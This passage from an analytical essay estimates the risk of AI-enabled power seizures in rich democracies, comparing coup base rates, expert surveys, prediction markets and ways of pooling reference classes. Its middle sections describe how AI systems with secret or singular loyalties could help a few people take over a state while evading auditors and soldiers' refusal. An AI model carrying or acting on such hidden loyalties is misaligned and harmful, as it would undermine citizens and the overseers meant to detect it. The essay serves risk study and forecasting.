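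Using only coups since 2011 lowers the all-states estimate to 7% and the ratio between the classes from 38 to 14. The ratio is also smaller for seizures by elected leaders than for coups. Democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s imply a ten-year risk of about 19% for democracies in general and 2.8% for rich ones, a ratio of about 7. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different lists and the 19% includes some coups. Still, it suggests that choosing the right income group matters less when forecasting seizures by elected leaders than when forecasting coups.

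Whether the United States is already in an episode could matter more than its income, though the worldwide figure of 77% is probably too high for an old, rich democracy.

### What 272 experts expected

People who study AI have also given probabilities that were not calculated from any of these reference classes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

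One of the 24 risks was "power centralization", which 80 of the experts listed as an area of their expertise. The definition covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful AI, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. On average, the experts gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from this by 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). They gave 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

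The 18% is almost the same as the 19% for coups in all states, but this is a coincidence. The 18% is for catastrophic harm, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion would qualify even if nobody seized a government. But an authoritarian takeover is one level lower on the scale, under "severe", so the seizure of one rich democracy might not qualify. The 18% also covers five years instead of ten, and harm anywhere in the world.

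The 18% may be too high even for the event it describes. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best generalist forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. Even with mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, perhaps because some experts put a few percentage points in the top category whatever the risk.

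The ranking may be more informative than the percentages. Power centralization ranked fourth by average severity, and 23.5% of all experts put it in their top three concerns, more than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. Mitigations also reduced the chance of catastrophe less for power centralization than for competition between AI developers, where it fell from 17% to 7%. One expert's explanation was that the organisations building AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits.

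The survey can't show which reference class is right. Saeri and colleagues list power centralization among the risks on which experts disagreed more, and say that the lack of historical base rates makes such estimates especially hard to calibrate. The 18% is therefore poor evidence for any base rate, because the experts surveyed had none to start from.

### Davidson's 10%

Davidson has given a number for something much closer to the standard question. Asked in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, he said 10% and called the number "very made up". He didn't give a period. If the risk were spread evenly over thirty years, it would be about 3.5% in the first ten, but if AI becomes powerful enough within a decade, most of the risk could fall within that decade.

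He reached the number by thinking through the steps. He expects a very small number of companies to develop superintelligent AI, and thinks their leaders will probably want somewhat more power. He is less sure that anyone would give AI systems a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that the plan would work. As an illustration, he gave two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, which makes 16%, and he treated that as roughly the same as 10%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a company and the executive branch could each attempt a coup, so perhaps the two risks should be added. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%.

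Davidson did not give the two routes separate probabilities, but he described what makes each one hard:

- A company would have exclusive access to its own best AI by default. Its secret loyalties would have to escape detection for years, though, and carry over into a military that uses hundreds of different systems from many contractors.
- A president would have to intervene in AI development to get exclusive access. But a president could demand loyal AI systems openly and claim a legitimate reason, so there would be no secret to discover.

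He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of the second kind of takeover, since their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. He thinks mature democracies have historically been robust to military coups and less so to elected leaders who remove checks, which largely matches the table.

His 10% is 20 times the 0.5% estimated from coups in rich democracies, but the two don't conflict, because the lower estimate covers only seizures without advanced AI. If both were right for the same ten years, and seizures with and without advanced AI were independent, the total probability would be about 10.5%, almost all of it based on an argument about AI.

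AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* considers a more extreme outcome, in which a chief executive effectively becomes dictator of the world. This should be less likely than someone taking control of any given country in the same period, since a world dictator would control every country.

### Forecasting platforms

There seems to be no public forecasting question on the probability of an AI-enabled seizure of power in a named country. The closest by title may be Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which stood at 34%. Only five people had traded on it, and it is unclear from the title whether people or AI systems would end up with the power.

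Questions about ordinary coups are more common, but they mostly concern unstable countries. Manifold's *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Mali 69% and Thailand 38%. At the all-states rate, an average country would have about a 25% chance of a successful coup over fourteen years. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) used Powell and Thyne's definition and covered the whole continent over six months. At Africa's rate for 2020 to 2024, the chance of at least one successful coup would be about 59%, compared with under 2% for an average African country over the same six months.

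Forecasts for the United States posted in October 2025 varied widely with the wording of the question. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the country would not be a democracy by 2030, but a 3% chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Manifold's *Will elements of the Trump administration attempt a coup*, a market with 15 traders, gave a 38% chance of an attempt by January 2029. Illegally obstructing the certification of an election could count as an attempt. On the broadest count, one in eight coup attempts in rich democracies has succeeded. At that rate, a 38% chance of an attempt would imply about a 5% chance of a successful coup.

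A commenter on the October 2025 list who had been Manifold's top trader called Manifold's markets very biased. He suggested asking whether Trump would be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, and expected odds below 5%. That question would be close to the standard one, but it covers only one person, one route and a shorter period.

Even with a well-worded prediction market, it would be hard to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 3% risk. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a coup happens within four years, and it trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 1% has to tie up 95 cents for four years to win 5 cents, when a savings account would pay more. Few traders make that bet, so the price stays too high. It would then be about 5 cents whether the real risk matched the record of coups in the richest democracies or was several times higher.

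## Judging classes by shared causal mechanism

One proposal is for forecasters to build a reference class from past cases that share the new case's causes, whether or not the cases look alike. If coups fail mainly because soldiers refuse to take part, the record of coups is a good guide to any seizure that soldiers could still refuse to join, but a poor guide to one in which machines do the soldiers' work.

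Chile's 1973 coup bears a strong but misleading resemblance to a common picture of AI takeover, in which a system that is supposed to serve the state hides its aims and then turns on it. On 11 September, tanks and aircraft attacked the palace of President Salvador Allende. Augusto Pinochet, whom Allende had put in charge of the army less than three weeks earlier, went on to rule for more than sixteen years.

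But tanks had also surrounded the palace on 29 June that year, and that attempt collapsed within hours because the army's commander, Carlos Prats, led loyal troops against it. By September Prats had resigned, and the plotters had allies at the top of the army, navy, air force and national police. The support of these commanders can explain why only the second attempt succeeded, since there were tanks outside the palace both times. An AI takeover might not need that support. The coup and an AI takeover do share one cause, because Allende couldn't tell what Pinochet intended, and a government might not be able to tell whom its AI systems serve. Chile is therefore some evidence about how easily rulers misjudge their subordinates, but very little about how often an AI takeover would succeed.

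### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky distinguishes a reference class from an analogy by comparing how much the new case differs from the past examples with how much those examples differ from one another. If the new case differs more, the forecaster is making an analogy. The students' essays clearly count as a reference class by this test. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he compares a sound forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

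Applying the shared-mechanism test to coups requires deciding which differences matter. The 245 successful coups since 1950 vary in region, national income, the rank of the plotters and the amount of violence. A general who seized a government with automated weapons might fall within the usual range on most of these. But in practically all of those coups, the plotters needed other soldiers to join them or stand aside, and in a fully automated seizure they would not. If AI only helped the general plan an ordinary coup, the new case would pass the test.

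The other classes give mixed results:

- Attempts in rich democracies met resistance from soldiers, legislators and crowds. A new attempt passes the test if it would still depend on such people.
- Elected leaders who dismantled checks range from Fujimori, who closed Peru's congress in a day, to Orbán, who took years. A president who used AI to put pressure on courts and the press would fit within that range, at least until he replaced the officials who could disobey him.
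- Bids for hegemony were all wars or threats of war between states, so an insider who takes over his own government fails the test. A government that already had a large lead in AI and then tried to dominate other states would come closer to passing.
- Cortés and Pizarro were both foreigners whom their opponents barely knew, and both relied on local allies. An AI company's chief executive differs from them much more than they differed from each other.
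- Monopolies include the atomic bomb, Bell's telephone patents and Alcoa's aluminium. They are so unlike one another that almost any new technology would pass.

The result for monopolies shows a weakness in the test. A forecaster can pass it by choosing a class so varied that nothing looks out of place, but such a class is nearly useless for forecasting. The test is more useful for ruling out classes than for choosing one, and it works only if the forecaster already knows which features affect the outcome.

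### What makes seizures succeed or fail

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines why some coups succeed and others fail. He compares three explanations, which *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) also uses. If a coup is like a battle, the side with more men and better weapons wins. If it is like an election, officers back the side they prefer. If it is a coordination game, officers back the side they expect to win, because they don't want to join the losers or start a civil war inside the army.

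Singh argues for the third explanation. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. According to The Strategy Bridge, this helps explain why coups usually involve few casualties and why plotters rush to capture radio stations. A confident broadcast can persuade the rest of the army that the outcome is already decided.

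A simple model makes the officer's choice clearer. Suppose that joining a coup that fails would cost him *L*, and that opposing one that succeeds would cost him *M*. If he thinks it will succeed with probability *q*, he should join when:

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *M*)

With *L* = 7 and *M* = 3, an officer joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 70% chance of success. If every officer expects it to fail, nobody joins and it fails, but if they all expect it to succeed, they all join and it succeeds. A coup in the same army, with the same weapons and opinion of the government, can therefore succeed or fail depending on what the officers expect.

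Small forces have exploited this. Forethought gives three examples: the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, the 60 troops in Dahomey and the ten soldiers in Ghana. It dates the coups in Dahomey (17 December 1967) and Ghana (31 December 1981) correctly, but the Gabonese coup began on 17 February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought states. French troops restored M'Ba within two days, so that coup failed by the seven-day threshold. Gabon is good evidence both that a small force can capture a capital and that outsiders can retake it.

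The numbers also exclude people who sympathised with the plotters. Maurice Kouandété, who led the coup in Dahomey, was popular among junior soldiers from the north. Jerry Rawlings had already led a coup in Ghana in 1979, and the economy had been getting worse under the government he overthrew the second time. These cases show that few people had to fight, but not whether the coups needed the agreement of many others.

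Late in 2025 an elite unit in Benin tried to seize power and managed to broadcast on television, but it failed to capture the president. According to the Journal of Democracy, it then took senior generals hostage, apparently to force negotiations. ADF Magazine reports that the attempt collapsed after regional security forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened. Foreign governments can therefore matter as much as the rest of the army in deciding whether a coup succeeds, at least in a small state with stronger neighbours, but no neighbour could stop a coup in the United States this way.

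Choulis and colleagues tested one part of the coordination argument by counting armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers around the world from 1979 to 2019. Countries with more armour had fewer coup attempts, whereas they should have had more if coups were battles. The predicted risk of an attempt was 3.5% a year at a low level of mechanisation, 1.8% at the 75th percentile and about 0.6% at the highest level.

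They argue that officers avoid starting a clash between armoured units because it would be so bloody. In the model above, raising *L* from 7 to 12 raises the required chance of success from 70% to 80%. Tanks are also easy to see coming and to block. In Turkey in 2016, civilians stopped many from leaving their bases. Alternatively, officers with expensive equipment may simply be happier, as the political scientist Samuel Huntington suggested when he advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys". The result held when Choulis and colleagues controlled for military spending, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but a comparison between countries can't rule it out.

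Rulers can also make coordination harder on purpose. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) studies counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside the army's command. She finds that coups are more likely to fail against such forces, but that creating a new force can provoke officers into an attempt. Counterbalancing works because a second group of armed people can decide to resist. If the army and the presidential guard both relied on AI systems from the same developer, a single secret loyalty built into those systems could compromise both forces.

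Selectorate theory is more useful for the period after a seizure. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors distinguish the selectorate, everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, from the winning coalition, the supporters the ruler needs to stay in power. If a ruler with a selectorate of one million needs 10,000 supporters and divides $1 billion equally among them, each gets $100,000. If a challenger would pick a new coalition of the same size at random, a supporter who helps the challenger take over has roughly a 1% chance of a place in it.

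If AI reduced the necessary coalition to 100 people, each member could get $10 million, and their chance of a place in a new ruler's coalition would fall to 0.01%. They would therefore have a strong reason to stay loyal. But a challenger with equally good AI would also need only 100 people, so the ruler's advantage depends on keeping the AI from challengers. The theory is less useful for the standard question, because a group could hold power for a week before paying anyone.

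### What AI would change

Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. It describes three risk factors that could weaken this protection, each by removing a different constraint.

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group. Using one in the military or government would remove the power of soldiers or civil servants to refuse an illegal order. Forethought gives the example of a military system whose developers train it to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A system that follows the letter of the law might accept a far-fetched legal excuse for a coup, where human soldiers might dismiss it.

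Other constraints would remain, because somebody has to buy and deploy the systems, and legislators, judges and officials can object while this happens. Forethought worries that they would object less during a war or another emergency. Human units would also remain for some time, and their officers would still have to guess who would win, but a large force that was certain to obey the plotter would make his success look more likely. Machines might also make a wrong guess less deadly. Armoured vehicles have crews who can be killed, but if fighting between drones killed few people, the fear of bloodshed that Choulis and colleagues describe would be weaker.

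AI systems could also refuse to help with a power grab. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It compares the models to the many people whose cooperation past power grabs needed. But the document covers the company's general-access models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully follow it. The rule is evidence of what one developer intends, but a forecaster would also want to know how models behave when a senior official gives them a plausible reason to break it.

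A secret loyalty removes a different constraint, the risk that somebody will report the plot. Human plotters have to recruit others, and each new recruit could inform on them. A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the army or ministry that uses it, and the person it really served might have no official position there. The institution's reluctance to give one person too much power would be no protection, because its leaders wouldn't know they had done so.

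The remaining constraints are technical. Forethought wrote in 2025 that hidden aims in AI systems were still basic and easy to discover, and that secretly putting one into a prominent system would be very difficult because it takes a lot of skilled work. It expects this to change if AI does most of that work. Detection might also improve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, so the experiment didn't test loyalty to a person. It still suggests that an auditor's access could matter as much as skill.

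Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. Their rivals couldn't respond with anything equally good. Exclusive access could also remove the warning that a military build-up used to give, since raising a private army has always taken time and involved many people who might talk. This route doesn't require the state to automate its own army. The group would still need factories, chips and electricity to build weapons, and these are easier to notice than software. The group would also have to act before its lead ended.

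Evidence on military adoption of AI is weaker than the scenarios require. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one developer to compromise everything, but the contracts are no evidence that machines are about to replace soldiers. US policy also requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, though one loyal operator might satisfy that requirement. Historically, protection against seizures of power came from thousands of people who could each refuse orders.

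### The classes compared by mechanism

The table below lists who a seizure depends on, who can stop it by refusing, how much warning others get and how easily they can reverse it. The entries for past cases are typical, with many exceptions, and those for AI are conjectures.

| Case | Who must cooperate | Who can refuse | Warning time | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups in all states | Some soldiers join and the rest stand aside | Officers and troops | Often hours | Often possible in the first days |
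| Coups in rich democracies | The same, and officials who keep the state running | Troops, officials, legislators and crowds | Often hours | Most known attempts collapsed within days |
| Elected leaders who dismantle checks | Party, officials and many voters | Judges, legislators, officials and voters | Years | Possible through elections, though sometimes only after many years |
| Bids for hegemony | The ruler's own army and population | Allies, rivals and conscripts | Months to years | Possible, usually through a major war |
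| Small expeditions | Large numbers of local allies | Those allies | Very little for the Incas | Low once the allies had lost their independence |
| Technological monopolies | Engineers, workers and investors | Employees, and courts if they can enforce a ruling | Months to decades | The monopoly ends when rivals catch up |
| AI with a singular loyalty | People who approve and deploy the systems | The same people beforehand, and very few afterwards | Possibly years before deployment, then very little | Low if most of the army is automated |
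| AI with secret loyalties | A few developers, or one executive whose AI systems do the work | Auditors, if they find the loyalty | Possibly none | Depends on forces and shut-off controls that the loyalty hasn't reached |
| Exclusive access to AI | The few people with access | Rivals, if they have comparable AI | Unknown | Depends on how long the lead lasts |

No past class matches an AI row in every column. A president who demanded loyal AI systems would at first resemble an elected leader who dismantles checks, because he would need months or years of purchases, appointments and legal arguments. Once the systems were in place, his final move would look more like South Korea's failed self-coup of 2024, but without soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A forecaster could use the record of elected leaders for the first stage but would have no good record for the second.

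The secret-loyalty row resembles the historical cases even less. Its closest match on warning time is an ordinary military plot, but ordinary plots become easier to discover as they grow, whereas a developer can copy an AI system without recruiting anyone. Small expeditions resemble exclusive access in that both involve a few people with an advantage their opponents don't understand. But they differ in the most important column, because Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies.

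The comparison rules out some figures. A forecaster shouldn't use the success rate of European bids for hegemony to estimate whether a chief executive could take over his own country, since the coalitions that defeated Napoleon have no obvious counterpart there. The length of Alcoa's monopoly doesn't help with that estimate either. Coups and elected leaders remain usable classes, but only for seizures, or stages of seizures, in which people can still refuse.

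### Adjusting the historical rate

The forecaster could start from the closest usable class and split its hazard into an attempt rate multiplied by a success rate, then adjust each rate for whatever AI changes. For rich democracies the hazard is about 0.05% a year, or 0.5% over ten years, and the record supports two ways of splitting it. In the richest democracies, counting either South Korea in 2024 or the US Capitol in 2021 as an attempt gives an attempt rate of 0.1% a year, and the record for all states suggests that half of attempts succeed. In the wider class of democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975, the broadest count gives eight attempts in about 2,100 country-years, or 0.4% a year, and one of the eight succeeded.

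Suppose the low factor is one half for both attempts and success, because AI helps governments catch plotters and defend themselves. The high factor for attempts is ten. The high factor for success is the number that raises the success rate to 100%, which is two in one column and eight in the other.

| Adjustment | Ten-year probability if attempts start at 0.1% a year and half succeed | Ten-year probability if attempts start at 0.4% a year and one in eight succeeds |
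|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both parts halved | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Attempts ten times as common, success rate halved | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Attempts ten times as common, success rate unchanged | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Attempts unchanged, every attempt succeeds | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Attempts ten times as common, every attempt succeeds | 9.6% | 34% |

The highest result is about 77 times the lowest in the first column and about 270 times the lowest in the second. The estimates for coups in all states and in the richest democracies differed by a factor of only 38. Two forecasters who both start from rich democracies could therefore disagree more than two who start from different classes.

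It also matters how the hazard is divided between the rate of attempts and their success rate. Both columns start from the same historical hazard of 0.5%, but if attempts against rich democracies usually fail today, their success rate has more room to rise. Whether that rate is now 50% or 12.5% therefore matters a great deal to someone who thinks AI would remove the main reason for failure.

The evidence is weakest for the attempt factor. Nobody has measured how many officials or executives would try to seize power if they no longer needed soldiers, and the factor of ten is an assumption. In the study of armoured vehicles, which measured how military technology relates to attempts, the risk fell by about half. But those vehicles had human crews, so the study is better evidence for including a factor below one than for any particular value for AI.

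Multiplication also can't account for the risk from the heads of AI companies, because the coup record leaves them out. The forecaster has to add that risk separately. The factors aren't independent either. Exclusive access to advanced AI would make secret loyalties easier to create and harder to find, and a better chance of success would tempt more people to try.

### Whether mechanisms are easier to agree on

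Someone could choose a mechanism to suit a conclusion, as people have done with reference classes. A worried forecaster might say that human refusal has prevented most seizures and that AI removes that obstacle. A sceptic might say that uncertainty about who will win has prevented most seizures, and that AI adds to this uncertainty because no general could be sure whose orders the machines would follow. Both accounts are plausible, but the first raises the estimate and the second lowers it.

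The research on armoured vehicles began with the same difficulty. Choulis and colleagues found respectable arguments that armour should make coups more likely, since it helps plotters seize key buildings and frighten off opponents, and others that it should make coups less likely. Even the coordination theory could support either prediction, because a column of tanks might convince everyone that the coup had already won, or the danger of a tank battle might deter anyone from starting one. They needed 40 years of data to choose between the two predictions, and no such data exist for automated armies.

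Hanson's worry about poorly grounded abstractions applies here too. Researchers can study soldiers' loyalty by looking at how they behaved in past coups. For an AI system, "loyalty" might mean that it obeyed its owner in tests, or that it would obey him during a constitutional crisis, and the first may be poor evidence of the second. A detailed story about an AI-enabled coup could also make it seem more likely than it is, much as detailed plans misled the Christmas shoppers.

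The best argument for judging classes by mechanism is that people can check claims about mechanisms one at a time, while they can't settle by observation whether AI is "more like" a coup or a conquest. For example, they can find out how many weapons need a human decision before they fire, how many people would have to approve an order to use them inside the country, and whether several AI developers supply the systems. Auditors can plant hidden loyalties in test models and measure how often other auditors find them. Researchers can ask models to help with simulated seizures, vary who gives the order and how that person justifies it, and count how often the models refuse.

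I think this is an advantage over arguing about resemblance, because two forecasters who disagree about a mechanism can at least name an observation that would change their minds. But nearly all of these checks concern whether an attempt would succeed. Data on who would try are much harder to get, since few people would tell a researcher that they would seize power if they could.

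## Weighting several classes

Comparing mechanisms rules out some reference classes but usually leaves more than one. A forecaster left with two classes, coups in all states (19% over ten years) and coups in the richest democracies (0.5%), needs a rule for choosing between them or a formula for combining them.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The best-known rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Rich democracies are a subset of all states, so for a rich democracy the rule seems to favour 0.5%.

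Forecasters who follow Reichenbach's rule can reach different estimates because they must decide what counts as reliable. If a class contains *k* independent events, the standard error of its rate is about 1/√*k* of the rate. Przeworski and Limongi's data include nine falls of democracies with incomes above $3,000, four above $4,000 and two above $5,000. A forecaster who tolerates an error of a third can therefore go no narrower than $3,000, which gives 7.8% over ten years. One who tolerates an error of a half can use $4,000 and gets 4.1%, and one who tolerates 71% can use $5,000 and gets 2.3%. Above $26,000 there are no coups, so the 0.5% estimate depends heavily on the Jeffreys prior.

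The rule also fails when neither class contains the other. The United States may be both a rich democracy (about 3%) and a democracy in an autocratization episode (77%). Reichenbach thought no formula could settle such a case and the only remedy was to collect statistics on the overlap. Here the overlap is the few better-off democracies that have had an episode. In a hand-picked sample of seven, three broke down.

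Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a better theory of what probability is would not remove the problem. It is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as a share of some class. But someone who divides the possibilities into equally likely cases also has to choose how to divide them, and someone who thinks of probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result has to choose which features belong to the set-up. A subjectivist, for whom probabilities are degrees of belief, can escape by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, but that theory permits both 19% and 0.5% for Canada and gives no reason to prefer either. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should let probability guide their decisions.

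Hájek thinks treating every probability as conditional can remove part of the problem. The chance of a coup is 19% given that a country is an average state and 0.5% given that it is one of the richest democracies, and these figures don't contradict each other. But he concedes that forecasters still face the practical problem of deciding which conditional probability to act on.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

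The simplest way to combine classes is a weighted arithmetic mean. If class *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and the forecaster gives it weight *wᵢ*, with weights that add up to one, then:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The forecaster converts each probability to odds, *oᵢ* = *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*), combines the odds and converts back:

*O* = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × …, and *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*)

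A probability of 19% is equivalent to odds of 0.235, and 0.5% to odds of 0.00503. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds is 0.0343, which is a probability of 3.3%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 9.8%, about three times as high.

| Weight on coups in all states | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
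| 75% | 14% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 17% | 14% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest class because it adds probabilities, and the lower class's probability is small. With equal weights, the class of all states contributes 9.5 of the 9.75 percentage points. Halving the estimate for rich democracies to 0.25% lowers the arithmetic mean only to 9.6%, while halving the estimate for all states lowers it to 5.0%. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so halving either estimate has a similar effect, lowering it to 2.4% or 2.2% respectively. Even with a weight of about 2.6%, all states would supply half of the arithmetic mean. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore focus on estimating the highest class and choosing its weight.

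The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability if exactly one class describes the country and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one. In that case, even a small chance that the country belongs to the 19% class matters. The geometric mean makes more sense if both estimates are noisy measurements of a single risk, each wrong by some unknown factor. Its drawback is that a single class with an estimate of zero makes the result zero, however little weight that class has.

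The formulas also handle new evidence differently. Suppose a forecaster decides that AI multiplies the odds of a seizure by five. The geometric pool gives 15% whether the forecaster adjusts the odds before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 28% if the forecaster adjusts each class before pooling, but 35% if the adjustment comes after. The two arithmetic results agree only if the forecaster also uses the evidence to revise the weights.

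Averaging is appropriate only for rival estimates of the same event. Coups and the dismantling of checks by elected leaders are separate routes to a seizure, so a forecaster should add their risks, without counting any event twice. For rich democracies, the total is at most about 3.3% (0.5% plus 2.8%). Averaging the two would give 1.7%, wrongly implying that adding a second route lowers the risk. The success rates of conquistadors and would-be hegemons shouldn't be included in either calculation without an estimate of how often such attempts occur.

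Equal weights also fit the record badly. With a 9.8% chance per decade, we would expect about ten successful coups in the richest democracies' 1,000 country-years, but there were none. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 10,000 if the country-years are independent, and about a third if they contain only as much information as 100 independent years.

### Letting the record set the weights

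Bayesian model averaging uses the record to revise the weights. The forecaster treats each class as a hypothesis about the country, calculates the probability *Lᵢ* of what has happened there if that hypothesis is true, and then updates:

new *wᵢ* = *wᵢLᵢ* / (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …)

If the two hypotheses start with equal weights and the country has had 50 years without a successful coup, the weight on all states falls from 50% to 27%, and the pooled estimate falls from 9.8% to 5.5%. This is because the chance of such a record is 36% at the all-states hazard of about 2% a year, but 98% at the hazard of the richest democracies. The United States has had no successful coup since its constitution took effect in 1789. If the hazard had been constant over that period, this longer record would reduce the weight on all states to under 1% and the estimate to 0.7%. These results are slightly too low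 because the country's years without a coup were already counted in the 0.5% estimate.

Davidson used this method in Open Philanthropy's report on AI timelines. His central case gave a 30% weight to each of three ways of counting trials (calendar years, researcher-years and computing power) and 10% to the hypothesis that general AI is impossible. He then updated these weights to account for the failure to build it so far, and got an 8% chance that it would be built by 2036. Applying the starting weights to his central estimates for the three ways of counting (4%, 8% and 15%) also gives about 8%, so the update seems to have made little difference. The starting weights mattered more, and Davidson says he set them by intuition.

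Another weakness is that Bayesian model averaging assumes exactly one of the models is true. A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post about using several reference classes, describes a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues on why the method often does worse in tests than cruder ways of combining models. As evidence builds up, Bayesian model averaging puts nearly all the weight on the best model, even when a mixture would fit better. Monteith and colleagues got better results by averaging over combinations of models. A country can easily be a mixture too, with the income of the richest democracies and the political conflict of much less stable ones.

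A hierarchical model avoids choosing between the classes. It assumes that groups of countries have different hazards spread around a common average, and it pulls each group's estimate toward that average. The less data a group has, the stronger the pull. In a simple version, the estimate for a group with *k* events in *n* country-years is:

*h* = (*k* + *mn*₀) / (*n* + *n*₀)

Here *m* is the average hazard and *n*₀ is the weight given to that average, measured in country-years of evidence. If hazards have a standard deviation of *s* across groups, *n*₀ is *m*/*s*². When groups differ a lot, *n*₀ is small and the average has little influence on the estimate. The table shows the formula applied to the richest democracies, with no coups in 1,000 country-years and an average hazard of 2%.

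| Standard deviation of hazards | *n*₀ in country-years | Weight on the all-states average | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 200 | 17% | 3.3% |
| 2% a year | 50 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 4% a year | 12.5 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

A researcher can estimate the standard deviation from the coup lists, so the weight on all states need not depend on intuition alone. A value of 2% or more seems plausible, since Africa's ten worst-affected countries had a hazard of about 9% a year while most countries have never had a successful coup. If so, the weight on all states should be a few percent at most, and the forecast for a rich democracy should be around 1% or lower. This conclusion is weaker if country-years are not independent. If the 1,000 years provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the middle row rises to 6.5%.

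The hierarchical model corrects for the size of a class but not for its relevance, because it assumes that the group being forecast is an ordinary member of the population of groups. This is arguably true of rich democracies without advanced AI, but it may not be true of countries where a few people control an AI workforce. The coup lists contain no data that could show how far such countries are from the average.

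### A pooled estimate for another AI risk

The closest precedent for pooling reference classes this way is Freitas-Groff's work on human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070. He weighted classes equally by default, gave less weight to any that largely repeated another, and occasionally made exceptions for classes he found especially convincing. He gave the most weight to the class of species that died out when a more capable species appeared, then to known extinction threats, and much less to everything else. The table shows his averages for the first fifty years.

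| Class | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable species appears | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Deaths caused by current AI systems | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Serious product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 0.032% |

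The arithmetic mean for all classes is about 116 times the geometric mean because his estimates span many orders of magnitude. This gap comes entirely from the choice of formula, and it is larger than the 38-fold gap between coups in all states and in the richest democracies. Before taking the geometric mean, he had to replace estimates of zero with the next-lowest value, since a single zero would have made the result zero.

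The species class helps explain Freitas-Groff's wide overall range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Half to two-thirds of large animal species or genera disappeared after humans arrived, depending on the measure. But he also considered other intelligent animals, which as far as he knew had caused no extinctions. Dividing the 50% for species by the eight great apes gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. His 6.69% and 0.524% are averages over entries like these, so they depend on which animals count as relatively superintelligent.

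The table gives the class of current AI systems a geometric mean of 0.139%, but the largest entry in that class is 0.104%. A mean cannot exceed the largest entry, so at least one figure in the table must be wrong. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, says none of the distributions he tried for deaths from AI incidents fitted the data, and invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet. He concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but also that few of his classes support a probability of extinction above one half.

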